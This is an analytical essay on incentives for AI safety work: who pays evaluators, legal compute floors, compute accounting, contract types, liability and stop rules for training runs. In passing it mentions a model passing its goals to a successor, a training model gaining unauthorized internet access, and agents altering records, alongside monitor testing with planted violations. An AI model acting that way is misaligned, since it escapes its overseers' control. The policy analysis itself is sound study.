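Often one set of long attempts can serve both purposes. An evaluator that gives a model 50 million tokens and records when it solves each task can also work out its score at 2.5 million or 10 million. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing results across a range of budgets in this way. However, a model that knows it has fewer tokens may work differently, and the evaluator still has to pay for the longest attempts. AISI is trying to reduce that cost by finding the smallest budget beyond which more tokens don't help a model solve harder tasks.

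### Who pays the evaluator

Evaluators' pay can give them a reason not to look very hard for problems, a possibility we have ignored so far.

Suppose a developer pays an outside evaluator a flat $5,000 to test a model for one dangerous ability, and each attempt costs the evaluator $10. The evaluator keeps $2,000 if it makes 300 attempts and $4,500 if it makes 50. If the model succeeds in 1% of attempts, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of revealing the ability, while 50 have a 39.5% chance. The developer can require 300 attempts in the contract, but it can't verify whether the evaluator wrote good instructions for the model or read the results carefully, so the evaluator can still save money on those.

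An evaluator paid a flat fee has an incentive to check less, and a developer that wants to release its model may not mind, because finding a problem could delay the release. If the developer also chooses next year's evaluator, an evaluator that wants to be rehired has an incentive to write a favorable report.

Research on company accounts gives some evidence of both problems. *Fee Pressure and Audit Quality* (Ettredge, Fuerherm and Li, 2014) found that in the 2008 recession, companies that paid less than the expected fee for their audit were more likely to have errors in their accounts. *Do Abnormally High Audit Fees Impair Audit Quality?* (Choi, Kim and Zang, 2010) found lower audit quality among clients that paid unusually high fees. Such fees may make an auditor reluctant to lose the client. Neither study assigned fees at random, and a company with poor financial controls might also bargain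 differently with its auditor. Still, together they suggest that raising the fee alone won't solve the problem if the client can take it away.

Evaluators of AI models get money from several sources. The UK government funds AISI. A grant from Schmidt Sciences supported *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems. OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems used in the GPT-5 Pro test, along with their solutions. Epoch kept the other 20 private, which allows it to check whether OpenAI's models do suspiciously well on the problems the company has seen.

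METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks in what it called a preliminary evaluation (METR, 2026). A full time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, so ten business days left little time to deal with problems. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post.

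METR had no fee to gain by skimping on Opus 5.5, but it depended on the developers for access to their models, and the developers had a say in what it published. There is no evidence that either company removed an unwelcome finding. Still, an evaluator that hopes to test a developer's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, even without being paid.

### The Gujarat experiment

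The best evidence on changing an auditor's incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements put the share at 59%.

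The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. At about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check whether the auditors had told the truth. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a pollution limit. The same auditors made fewer false reports under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn about their pollution.

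A fixed fee alone would still have rewarded auditors for staying at home and inventing the numbers. It helped in Gujarat because the plant no longer controlled the fee, so an auditor couldn't earn more by pleasing the plant. Because auditors were assigned at random, pleasing the plant couldn't win them its business for the next year either. Repeating some of the measurements addressed the temptation to invent them, because it let the payer verify accuracy. If technicians re-check a fifth of all measurements, an auditor who invents five has a 67% chance of having at least one of them re-checked.

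The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the fixed fee contributed. The fee might have done very little without the re-checks.

### Audits of AI developers

Outside checks on AI developers are due to expand. Illinois plans annual audits from 2028, the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 provides for external auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

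Requiring an outside auditor doesn't settle who chooses the auditor, who pays it, or who re-checks its work. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor under any of these arrangements, the auditor will face the same temptation to please its client as Gujarat's auditors did under the old rules. If someone else pays but nobody checks a sample of the work, the auditor can put its own interests first, and a flat fee will still reward it for doing less.

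Re-checking an AI evaluation is also harder than re-measuring a chimney's emissions. Suppose one evaluator makes 50 attempts and finds nothing, and a second makes another 50 and finds a dangerous ability. If the model's true success rate were 1% per attempt, this would happen about 24% of the time even if both evaluators worked honestly and well. A payer that punished the first evaluator would often be punishing bad luck. The payer could instead check the records of the attempts to see whether the evaluator made as many as it claimed and gave the model enough tokens and the right tools.

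A payer can't discover a test that nobody thought of by checking records. To find one, the payer would need a second evaluator to design its own tests, which costs far more than repeating a few old ones.

Random assignment would be difficult too, because few organisations can test the most advanced models. A developer that is assigned the same three evaluators every few years has almost as much reason to stay on good terms with them as if it had chosen them. It may also object to sharing its secrets with an organisation it didn't pick.

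Evaluators who work inside a company could solve some of these problems, because they could examine the records directly and might not have to fit their tests into ten business days. But they would work alongside the people whose models they judge, and they would still have a reason to avoid upsetting the company if it can end the arrangement when it likes.

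## Should the law fix a minimum share of compute for safety?

Evaluators who work inside an AI company could check how it divides its compute as well as what its models can do. Some researchers want the law to rely on such checks and set a *compute floor*, a minimum share of a developer's compute for a stated use. A floor for safety research would stop managers from cutting the share when chips are scarce, but it would also give them a reason to label other work as safety research.

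### From a third of budgets to a quarter of compute

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made an early call for a minimum in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), asking large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Their broad list of problems to work on included tests for dangerous abilities and defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks. They set the minimum as a share of spending rather than compute, and appealed directly to the companies and funders instead of proposing a law.

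The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, set out a more detailed plan for legal minimums in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The group wrote it in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had called for tools to slow the automation of AI research, and describes its ideas as tentative. One option would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable.

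The 70% floor is meant to slow capability research while companies keep earning money. It would be a drastic change, since Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026. The proposal would also ban companies from training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data from outside, because otherwise the compute that served customers could still help build the next model.

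The minimum share of compute for safety would start at about 5% and rise to roughly 25% once the rules worked. The team proposing it wants to pilot a minimum of 5% to 20% now, and is confident that strict limits would be right once AI can fully automate software engineering. Team members' median dates for that range from 2027 to 2030.

### Why the research has to be public

A floor that required only "safety research" would encourage companies to relabel other work as safety, much as Medicare's prices encouraged upcoding. The company knows far more about its experiments than the regulator does, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work. The Project therefore wants the regulator to check whether the company has published the results and the code, which is simpler.

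Suppose an experiment would show how to make models more capable, and its compute costs 10. If the company keeps the result secret, it gains 15, mostly by getting ahead of its rivals. If it has to publish, its rivals get the same improvement and it gains only 2. The experiment is therefore worth running for the company only if it can keep the result secret.

Publication may not fully remove the temptation to relabel capability work as safety work. Under a floor, the company has to spend the 10 on published work anyway, so it will compare the gain of 2 from the capability experiment with the gain from a real safety experiment. If the safety experiment would gain it only 1, the capability experiment is still the better choice for the company. But relabelling gains the company much less than it would if the work were secret, and outsiders can read the results and complain. A company could also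 meet the floor by donating compute to non-profit safety groups, which have no products to improve.

Publication can make the research less useful. A company won't want to use its newest code and methods in an experiment if it has to reveal them, so it may study older or simpler models instead. A safety method that works on those may fail on the model the company is about to release.

The authors would allow some exceptions for this reason. Companies could withhold code that reveals a model's design, for example, and researchers could ask an auditor for permission to withhold more. The auditor would see the full records and make sure any advance in capabilities still became public. The authors also consider a minimum without required publication a competitive alternative. Auditors would then confirm that the work was safety research, estimate how much it could improve the company's models,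 and adjust the minimum accordingly. This would keep the research relevant, but it would again require the judgment that publication was meant to avoid.

### Customers or capability research?

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two main sources of extra compute for safety, customer use and capability research.

The model follows one company from the point where AI automates software engineering to the point where it outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months. The company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

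A regulator picks the split that makes this catastrophe least likely, within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No stage of AI progress can arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the company.

Safety research builds up knowledge, which reduces the danger in every later month. Compared with full speed, the company learns at a rate of

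½ + ½√(safety share ÷ 5%).

The first half is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what the company finds out from models already in use. The second half has diminishing returns. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% makes the company learn only 36% faster, but the knowledge accumulates. With a 5% share, the monthly danger after 18 months is 21% of what it would be without any safety knowledge, compared with 12% for a 14.8% share.

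Customers face diminishing returns too, because the value of their service rises with the square root of their compute. If their share falls from 45% to 35.2%, they lose 22% of their compute but only about 11.5% of the value, which is the largest loss in value the regulator allows. Moving the freed compute to safety raises the safety share from 5% to 14.8%.

| Plan | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Modelled chance of catastrophe |
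|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant shares, customers pay | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Two stages, customers pay | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Twelve stages, customers pay | 50% | over a third, falling to 5% | the rest | 51% |

In the model, safety compute does the most good early. Knowledge gained in the first month reduces the danger in every later month, and customers give up less because the company's total compute is still small. A constant floor therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 58%, rather than the achievable 51%.

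All three plans that raise safety's share of compute take the extra compute from customers. If it came from capability research instead, customers would keep their share but get better models later. Each percentage point moved from capability research to safety delays the end of the period by about three days. This delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so a point taken from capability research reduces the danger 25% more than a point taken from customers.

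Which source is cheaper depends on what happens when capability research ends and its compute becomes free. If customers can use that compute at once, every month of delay costs them a lot of service. If they can't, they lose little by waiting. In Gan's baseline, the regulator should begin to take compute from capability research if customers' service would improve by less than 34% at the end of the period, where

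improvement = √(customers' share afterwards ÷ 35.2%) − 1.

This gives a threshold of 63.5% for customers' share of compute afterwards. If customers could use 95% of compute, their service would improve by 64%, so the compute for extra safety work should come from their share. If they could use only 45%, their service would improve by 13%, and some of the compute for safety should come from capability research too.

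The threshold is sensitive to the company's starting point and to how highly customers value extra compute. When capability research already takes more than 64% of compute, slowing it is the better choice whatever customers can use afterwards. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that extra safety compute at such a company should come from capability research. But that 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%. Gan also cites an estimate of about half for OpenAI in 2025. A law that required every company to take the compute from the same source could therefore be wrong for some of them.

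### What the modelled risks mean

The fall from 75% to 51% starts from an illustrative figure, so it isn't an estimate of what a floor would achieve. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain about how hard the problem is. Gan also took from that example the judgment that careful regulation could reduce the risk to 40%, and used it to set the productivity of safety research. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the same kind of plan reduces it to 14%. In both cases the total danger over the period falls by about half, because the assumed productivity hardly changes.

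The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the best experts. If the danger continues after that, a constant plan with the same cost to customers leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99%. The modeled regulated company has no interests of its own and uses its compute as instructed, so the results can't show whether a real company would relabel its work.

Gan's model is more useful for explaining why people disagree. The AI Futures Project would begin with a small safety floor and raise it, whereas the best plans in Gan's model begin with a large share and lower it. Part of the difference is practical, because a regulator needs time to learn how to enforce a floor, which it could do in a pilot before the dangerous period begins. But the AI Futures Project also thinks that time is worth more near the end, when more capable AI can help with safety research. In Gan's baseline,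 safety research is equally productive throughout. The best plan could shift safety compute towards the end, relative to customers' use, only if that productivity rose more than threefold over the period.

The AI Futures floors would also slow AI progress far more than the plans in the table. By Gan's formula, cutting the share for capability research from 50% to 5% would delay the end of the period by about 15 months, which exceeds the model's 12-month limit. The delay would be about 10 months if, as AI Futures assumes, published safety work advanced capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

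Whether the United States could accept such a delay depends mainly on China. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind, but estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't copy and learn from American ones. On this view, limiting American companies' compute would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, because Chinese companies would have less to copy.

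### Checking how companies use their compute

The companies don't yet keep the records that a legal minimum would require. According to Gan, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it plans its compute as a single pool rather than by workload, and its figure for safety's share of compute relied on one week of best-effort labels.

The logging scheme that Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026 would provide better records. A company would log its computing jobs, convert the hours on different chips into one unit, and then use AI and human reviewers to divide the work into capabilities and non-capabilities. Every two weeks or so, it would publish the totals with an error estimate, and an outside auditor would verify them.

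In their example of such a report, 64% of compute goes to capability research, 4% to other research, 4% to programs that check for misuse, and 19% to customers. Another 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training, and 7% is idle. This company would be 21 percentage points short of a 25% safety floor that counted only the other research, and 17 points short if the floor also counted the misuse checks.

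The definition of capability research matters even more. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. That is sensible for verifying a slowdown, because companies might hide capability research. Under a minimum safety share, it could stop some of the most valuable safety work from counting, while a narrower definition of capability research would let companies count a good deal of ordinary product development as safety work.

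The accounts could also discourage safety work by accident. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that unclear accounting creates loopholes in laws that apply only above a certain cost or amount of compute. One aim of their principles is to avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks. If compute used in safety tests counted towards such a threshold, for example, a company just below it would have a reason to test less.

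Dean and Larsen propose that companies describe about 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects in each report, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a company had misclassified 10% of the compute in that category, the sample would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time. If it had misclassified 2%, the chance would be about 45%. An auditor would still have to recognise the misclassification from the description.

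Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat. With the extra auditing, they claim an error of 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 25% for safety might be providing only 19%, and one that reported 5% might be providing nothing. The AI Futures plan allows for this by setting its first minimum low enough that companies would do little harm even if they spent all of it on capabilities.

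Auditors also need access to the records. The newsletter thezvi reports that AI companies have given outside evaluators some access, but less than an employee could have, partly to protect trade secrets. An auditor who can't open the code behind a job has to trust the company's label. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their totals in documents that carry liability, such as financial disclosures, so that executives have their own reasons to make sure the labels are right.

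### Spending without results

Even perfect accounts would show only that a company had used its chips for safety research, not whether anyone had learned anything or whether the company had acted on the findings. A company could study a dangerous tendency in a model for months at the required level of compute, publish the results, and release the model anyway.

The worked model suggests that a floor wouldn't need to be precise, as long as the provider spent the money well. At a fixed price, a provider that counted 30% of the benefit spent 9 on safety, for a net benefit of 51. The best amount to spend was 100, but any floor between 9 and 289 would produce a higher net benefit than 51. If part of the money bought nothing useful, the range would be narrower. With a floor of 100, at least 57 would have to go to useful work for the floor to raise the net benefit.

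A high floor imposed suddenly makes waste more likely. Anthropic probably uses around 4% of its compute for safety, so a 25% floor would require about six times as much. If the company didn't have enough good experiments ready, its staff would have a reason to choose ones that use a lot of compute.

A legal minimum can also lead some companies to use less compute for safety. Suppose one company would have used 10% of its compute for safety and another 2%, and the law sets the minimum at 5%. The second company has to raise its share, but the first can cut its share to 5% and tell critics that it meets the national standard. If both do exactly what the law requires and have the same amount of compute, the safety share of their combined compute falls from 6% to 5%. A higher minimum avoids that fall but makes waste more likely.

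The AI Futures proposal's main answer to these problems is to adjust the floor over time. The regulator would watch whether the floor was producing progress in safety without much progress in capabilities, and raise it only if the results were good. Publication should help, since outside researchers could point out worthless experiments. But safety research has no agreed measure of progress, so a regulator could easily end up judging it by the number of papers. The proposal would measure capabilities with something like Epoch AI's index, which could show whether the floor had slowed AI development but not whether it had made AI development safer.

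### Limits on risk

The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer to regulate risk directly. Several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to catastrophe. The government would cap the weighted average of their estimates, for instance at 1% a month. The project acknowledges that a 1% monthly risk is enormous by the standards of aviation, where regulators allow about a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

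Under a risk limit, a company would get credit for precautions that don't count toward a compute floor. If it caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to the next model, the best response would be to withdraw the model until the company had fixed the problem. Withdrawing it wouldn't help the company meet a 25% floor, but it would lower the assessors' estimates of risk. The company could also choose a less efficient design that is easier to monitor. And it could keep developing its models quickly whenever it had good evidence that this was safe.

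Risk limits have serious problems of their own. Nobody can measure a 1% chance of catastrophe the way an auditor can count chip-hours. Companies would press assessors for lower risk estimates, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. A compute floor applies the same percentage to every company, which makes corruption easier to spot.

A monthly limit may also do little for research that takes years to pay off, because a company can satisfy the assessors with precautions that work now. This is a reason to keep a safety floor even after a risk limit exists. The authors would introduce the simpler rules first and move to risk limits once there are assessors good enough to apply them.

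The Institute for Progress, a think tank, is more cautious about legal requirements. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose that the government wait until automated AI research passes a defined danger threshold before encouraging companies to move compute to customers or safety research. They want companies to publish how they divide their compute but advise against requiring this by law, and they warn against creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. They also suggest that a government agency could subsidise compute for companies' alignment teams, so that the public would pay part of the cost that a legal minimum places entirely on the company.

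## Which payment rules protect safety better?

The subsidy that the Institute for Progress suggests would cover part of the cost of safety but none of a company's other costs. By contrast, reimbursing a share of every cost weakens the search for waste, so in the worked model it can't raise the total net benefit beyond about 127 out of a possible 150.

Payers have several other ways to support safety or make neglecting it expensive. These methods differ mainly in what the payer, a court or a regulator has to observe.

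| Rule | What somebody has to observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share all costs | The total bill | Less effort to cut waste |
| Reimburse safety costs separately | Which costs are for safety | Relabelling |
| Pay extra for unusually costly jobs | The cost of each job and the reason for it | No help with safety on ordinary jobs |
| Reward or penalise measured results | The results | Neglect of whatever nobody measures |
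| Make the provider liable for harm | The harm and its cause | The provider can't pay for a very large accident |
| Stop work until a safeguard is in place | Whether the safeguard is good enough | Pressure to accept a weak safeguard |

### Reimbursing safety separately

If the payer covers 70% of what the provider spends on safety and pays a fixed price for everything else, each dollar of safety spending costs the provider 30 cents, so it spends the best amount, 100. The provider still keeps every dollar it saves elsewhere, so it also puts the best amount of effort into cutting waste.

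| Payment rule | Safety spending (s) | Cost-cutting effort (e) | Total net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price for everything | 9 | 10 | 101 |
| 65% of all costs | 73 | 3.5 | 127 |
| 70% of safety costs only | 100 | 10 | 150 |

The gain depends on the payer being able to tell safety spending from other spending. If the provider can book half of its other costs as safety, the payer unknowingly covers 35% of those costs. Effort falls to 6.5 and the total to about 144. If the provider can book everything as safety, the payer again covers 70% of all costs and the total falls to 125.5, which is still close to what the best single rate would achieve.

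Relabelling could do more damage in practice than in the model, because a provider may make purchases it would otherwise have skipped. If 70% of safety spending is reimbursed, a provider gains by buying anything it values at more than 30 cents per dollar of the price, as long as it can pass the purchase off as safety spending.

As with general reimbursement, the payer can choose the wrong share. A provider that counts 50% of the benefit instead of 30% would again overspend on safety, and the total would be about 106, compared with 125 under a plain fixed price. A cap greatly reduces this problem. If the payer reimburses 70% of only the first 100 of safety spending, any provider that counts between 30% and 100% of the benefit will spend exactly 100. The payer then needs only a rough idea of how much safety spending is enough, because even with a cap of 200, the provider that counts 50% would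 spend 200 and the total would still be about 133.

The bill for compute may be much lower than its true cost. Suppose, as before, that each dollar of chip time costs an AI company two dollars once it counts the profit it forgoes. Reimbursing 70% of the bill still leaves the company with a cost of $1.30 per dollar of chip time, so it raises its safety spending only from about 2.3 to 5.3. Extra chips would help more than money, but a company that was using 6 units for safety and received 10 more for that purpose could move its own 6 to product work, so safety would gain only 4. A public agency could avoid this by paying only for compute above the company's previous level, but it would need reliable records of that level.

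Outside researchers have no products competing for the chips. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to provide compute for independent testing by two research organisations, Apollo Research and Transluce. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A government or foundation grant could pay for the same compute without giving the developer this influence, but the researchers would still need the developer's permission to study an unreleased model.

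### Letting the provider choose

A payer who can't tell an easy job from a hard one can offer two contracts and let the provider pick. Suppose the two kinds of job are equally likely, and an easy one costs 100 and a hard one 140. The provider can cut either cost by 20, but its manager finds the effort as burdensome as losing 10.

A provider with a hard job will accept a single fixed price only if it is at least 130, since the work will cost 120 and the effort another 10. Full reimbursement costs the payer 100 or 140, an average of 120. If the payer instead offers a choice between a fixed price of 91 and full reimbursement, a provider with an easy job takes the fixed price, because it can reduce the cost to 80 and make a profit of 1 after accounting for its effort. A provider with a hard job would lose money at that price, so it chooses reimbursement. The payer then pays 91 or 140, an average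 of 115.5, which is less than under either contract alone.

Laffont and Tirole's best scheme extends this idea to a menu of contracts, each with its own fixed sum and reimbursement share. Firms that expect lower costs pick contracts with smaller shares. Designing such a menu takes more information than most payers have, and menus are rare in practice.

A short menu of contracts can do nearly as well as the best menu. Rogerson (2003), in *Simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement and regulation*, showed that a choice between a fixed price and full reimbursement achieves at least three quarters of the best menu's gain. *Simple menus of cost‐based contracts with monotone optimal effort* explains that this result assumes every underlying cost within a range is equally likely. Chu and Sappington (2007), in *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts*, found that Rogerson's pair can do badly when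 high costs are more likely than low ones. A pair that replaces the fixed price with a cost-sharing contract always secures more than 73% of the gain in the settings they studied.

*Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies to Motivate the Efficient Implementation of Distributed Energy* (Brown and Sappington, 2018) concludes that regulators typically gain very little by letting electricity distributors choose among cost-sharing rules.

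Menus have a more basic problem for safety, because a careless provider also has low costs. In the example, a provider with a hard job could cut its cost from 140 to 120 through effort, and then to 70 by skipping tests that cost 50. It would choose the fixed price of 91 and come out 11 ahead after accounting for its effort. The payer would think it had found an efficient provider. A menu is therefore safest where the payer can check the tests or pays for them separately.

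### When nobody can specify the work

Menus work because the provider knows roughly what the job will cost. In safety research, both sides may be unable to estimate the cost because neither can describe the job in advance.

Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, modelled this problem using facts about private construction. A buyer can reduce later surprises by paying for a detailed design before work starts. Any remaining surprise means a costly renegotiation under a fixed price, whereas under cost-plus the buyer pays for the change, but the builder has less reason to economise. They concluded that cost-plus is better for more complex projects. Chakravarty and MacLeod (2006), in *Construction Contracts*, went further and found that when more design would be worth little, the client does best to plan nothing in advance, pay the contractor's costs and direct the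 work as it proceeds.

They also describe a useful compromise in standard American building contracts. Suppose a homeowner accepts a bid of $5,000 to paint a house pink, then learns that local rules allow only grey and impose a $10,000 fine for pink. A painter who could insist on the original contract could demand thousands of dollars for agreeing to the change. The standard contracts let the client order the change and pay only the extra cost, in this case $1,000 for new paint. The contractor must keep records that prove the cost.

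A developer could hire an AI evaluator in the same way, paying a fixed fee for an agreed set of tests, with more available at cost if a result looked odd. It would be better to give the evaluator or a regulator the right to order these extra tests, up to some limit, because a developer that wanted to release its model might prefer not to.

Weapons buyers use different payment rules for different stages of work. The US government usually reimburses costs while a contractor is still developing a weapon. Harmon and Arnold (2013), in *Choice of Contract Type and Other Policy Initiatives for Reducing Contract Prices*, found fixed prices best for producing a series of weapons whose design is mature and stable. For services, whose quality is harder to specify and measure, they suggested that sharing savings and overruns with the contractor might work better for the government than a plain fixed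 price.

Most frontier AI safety research resembles the development stage. A researcher who wants to know whether a future model might deceive its users can't list every necessary experiment beforehand, and the next model may make half the list obsolete. Cost reimbursement suits this work better, preferably with a limit on the total and a payer who understands the research. Running an existing test 300 times is closer to series production, so a fixed price per run makes sense. Monitoring falls in between, because the methods keep changing but a company can count the work it monitors and set the allowance in proportion.

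*Incentive versus Transaction Costs* (2000), the working paper that preceded Bajari and Tadelis's article, also concluded that buyers should make the more complex products themselves. This supports having safety teams inside AI companies, where a manager can redirect an experiment without renegotiating a contract. But managers who have other uses for the money then regain control of the safety budget.

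Paying extra for unusually costly jobs, as Medicare does for some hospital patients, reduces providers' losses from unexpected costs without reimbursing every job. Suppose the price is 100 and the payer also covers 80% of any cost above 150. If a job ends up costing 250, the provider loses 70 instead of 150 and has less need to drop tests to survive. But on a job that costs less than 150, the provider still pays for every dollar of testing, so the rule doesn't reduce the incentive to skimp on ordinary jobs.

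The payer also has to find out why a job was expensive. Otherwise a provider whose costs have already passed 150 has little reason to control them. An AI evaluator's contract could instead tie the extra payment to specific findings, such as signs that the model cheated on the tests. The evaluator might exaggerate a finding to get the money, but someone else could check the transcripts.

### Paying for results and for harm

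A payer who can measure the result can reward it and leave the method and the cost to the provider. In the Gujarat experiment, repeating some of the auditors' measurements made it possible to pay them for accuracy. Serious AI accidents are too rare to base pay on, but a payer can get more frequent results to measure by planting harmless violations for a monitor to find.

Suppose a payer plants 20 violations and pays the provider a bonus if its monitor catches at least 15. A provider whose monitor catches 90% of such violations on average will earn the bonus about 99% of the time, and one whose monitor catches 50% will earn it about 2% of the time. The payer can therefore tell good monitoring from bad with a small test. But the provider will tune its monitor to the kinds of violation it expects and neglect kinds that nobody has thought to plant, so the payer has to keep inventing new kinds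 and keep them secret.

Liability requires no measurement until someone gets hurt. Its main limit is that a provider can't pay more than its assets. The earlier firm with $20 million, for example, saved money by skipping a $2 million test that would have halved a 1% chance of $1 billion of harm. If the law required the firm to insure against the full $1 billion, a fair premium would be $10 million without the test and $5 million with it, so running the test would save the firm $3 million overall.

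This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm ran the test properly. If it can't, it will charge the same premium either way, and the firm will have even less reason to run the test than it had without insurance, because the insurer now pays for the accident. Compulsory insurance therefore makes most sense for precautions that an insurer can inspect, and for harm that is large but not unlimited, since it couldn't compensate anyone for a permanent loss of human control over AI.

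### Audits, fines and subsidies in one model

A subsidy or an audit can also fail if it targets the wrong company. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in chatbots to answer customers. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. The supplier isn't liable, but it can charge more for a safer model.

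The supplier chooses how much safety training to do and then bargains with each firm over its fee. Each firm can add training of its own before it competes for customers. The firm's cost per unit sold is

cost = F + D/Nᵝ.

Here F is the cost when the model is perfectly trained, D reflects how expensive accidents are, and N is the total safety training the firm benefits from, including the useful part of the supplier's training. The exponent β measures how quickly training reduces accidents.

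Each firm adds training until the next unit costs more than it saves. If β is 1, doubling the training halves the avoidable cost. In that case, a fine that makes accidents four times as expensive doubles the total training the firm wants, and so does a subsidy that covers three quarters of its training costs. The firms pay for the improvement under the fine, while the public pays for most of it under the subsidy.

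The supplier may invest too little because bargaining gives it only part of the value of a safer model. The firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, since each wants an advantage over the others. But more competition doesn't always improve safety, because it also leaves the firms with less profit to protect.

Auditing the supplier improves safety only if the audit requires the supplier to provide more training than the firms want in total. Suppose each firm wants 100 units of training. The supplier's training provides the equivalent of 40, and the firm adds 60. If an audit forces the supplier's contribution up to 70, the firm adds only 30, and the total is still 100. Subsidizing the supplier also leaves the total unchanged while the firms are still adding training of their own, but subsidizing the firms would raise it. A regulator could also require more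 than 100 in the final product and let the companies divide the work. In an earlier model that Tsoy discusses, weak safety rules could reduce investment, which doesn't happen here.

Very strict rules can make the model too expensive to use or drive the supplier out of the market. Fines and audits also lower profits, which may slow adoption.

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, so the model doesn't cover what happens when companies relabel spending or auditors please their clients. The firms in the model are all alike, and AI access doesn't let one of them drive the others out. The main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. In a catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on people who aren't the travel agency's customers, so the agency would have little reason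 to add training. An audit of the supplier would then replace less of the agency's own effort and could do more good than it does in the model.

### Stopping work until a safeguard is ready

A regulator can set a safety standard instead of a fixed budget. If a required safeguard takes 10 units of compute, the developer uses 10, and if it takes 60, the developer uses 60 or waits. A compute floor sets a minimum amount of compute but leaves the level of safety uncertain.

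OpenAI proposed a rule of this kind on September 28, 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a company would have to document why the run was safe. Ideally, the document would be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, but OpenAI treats full ones as a distant goal because new abilities can emerge unpredictably as models improve.

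Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should use versions of the model in training to attack their own closed test environments and find the gaps, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. They should also keep records that agents can't alter. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

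Under a stop rule, management can lose more by refusing a safety team's request for compute. Suppose the team can finish a safeguard in two weeks with 20 units of compute, or in eight weeks with 5, and each week of delay to training costs the company as much as 10 units. If training can go ahead without the safeguard, management saves 15 units by giving the team only 5. If training has to wait for the safeguard, the extra 15 units bring it forward by six weeks, which is worth 60 units. Management then has a commercial reason to provide the compute, much as the owner of a nuclear reactor has a reason to pay for repairs that prevent a shutdown.

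OpenAI has accepted some of these delays. In August 2026, many projects involving its Astra model were still on hold until their computing environments met stricter standards, and the company was moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026)). After a model in training got limited internet access on September 20, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases.

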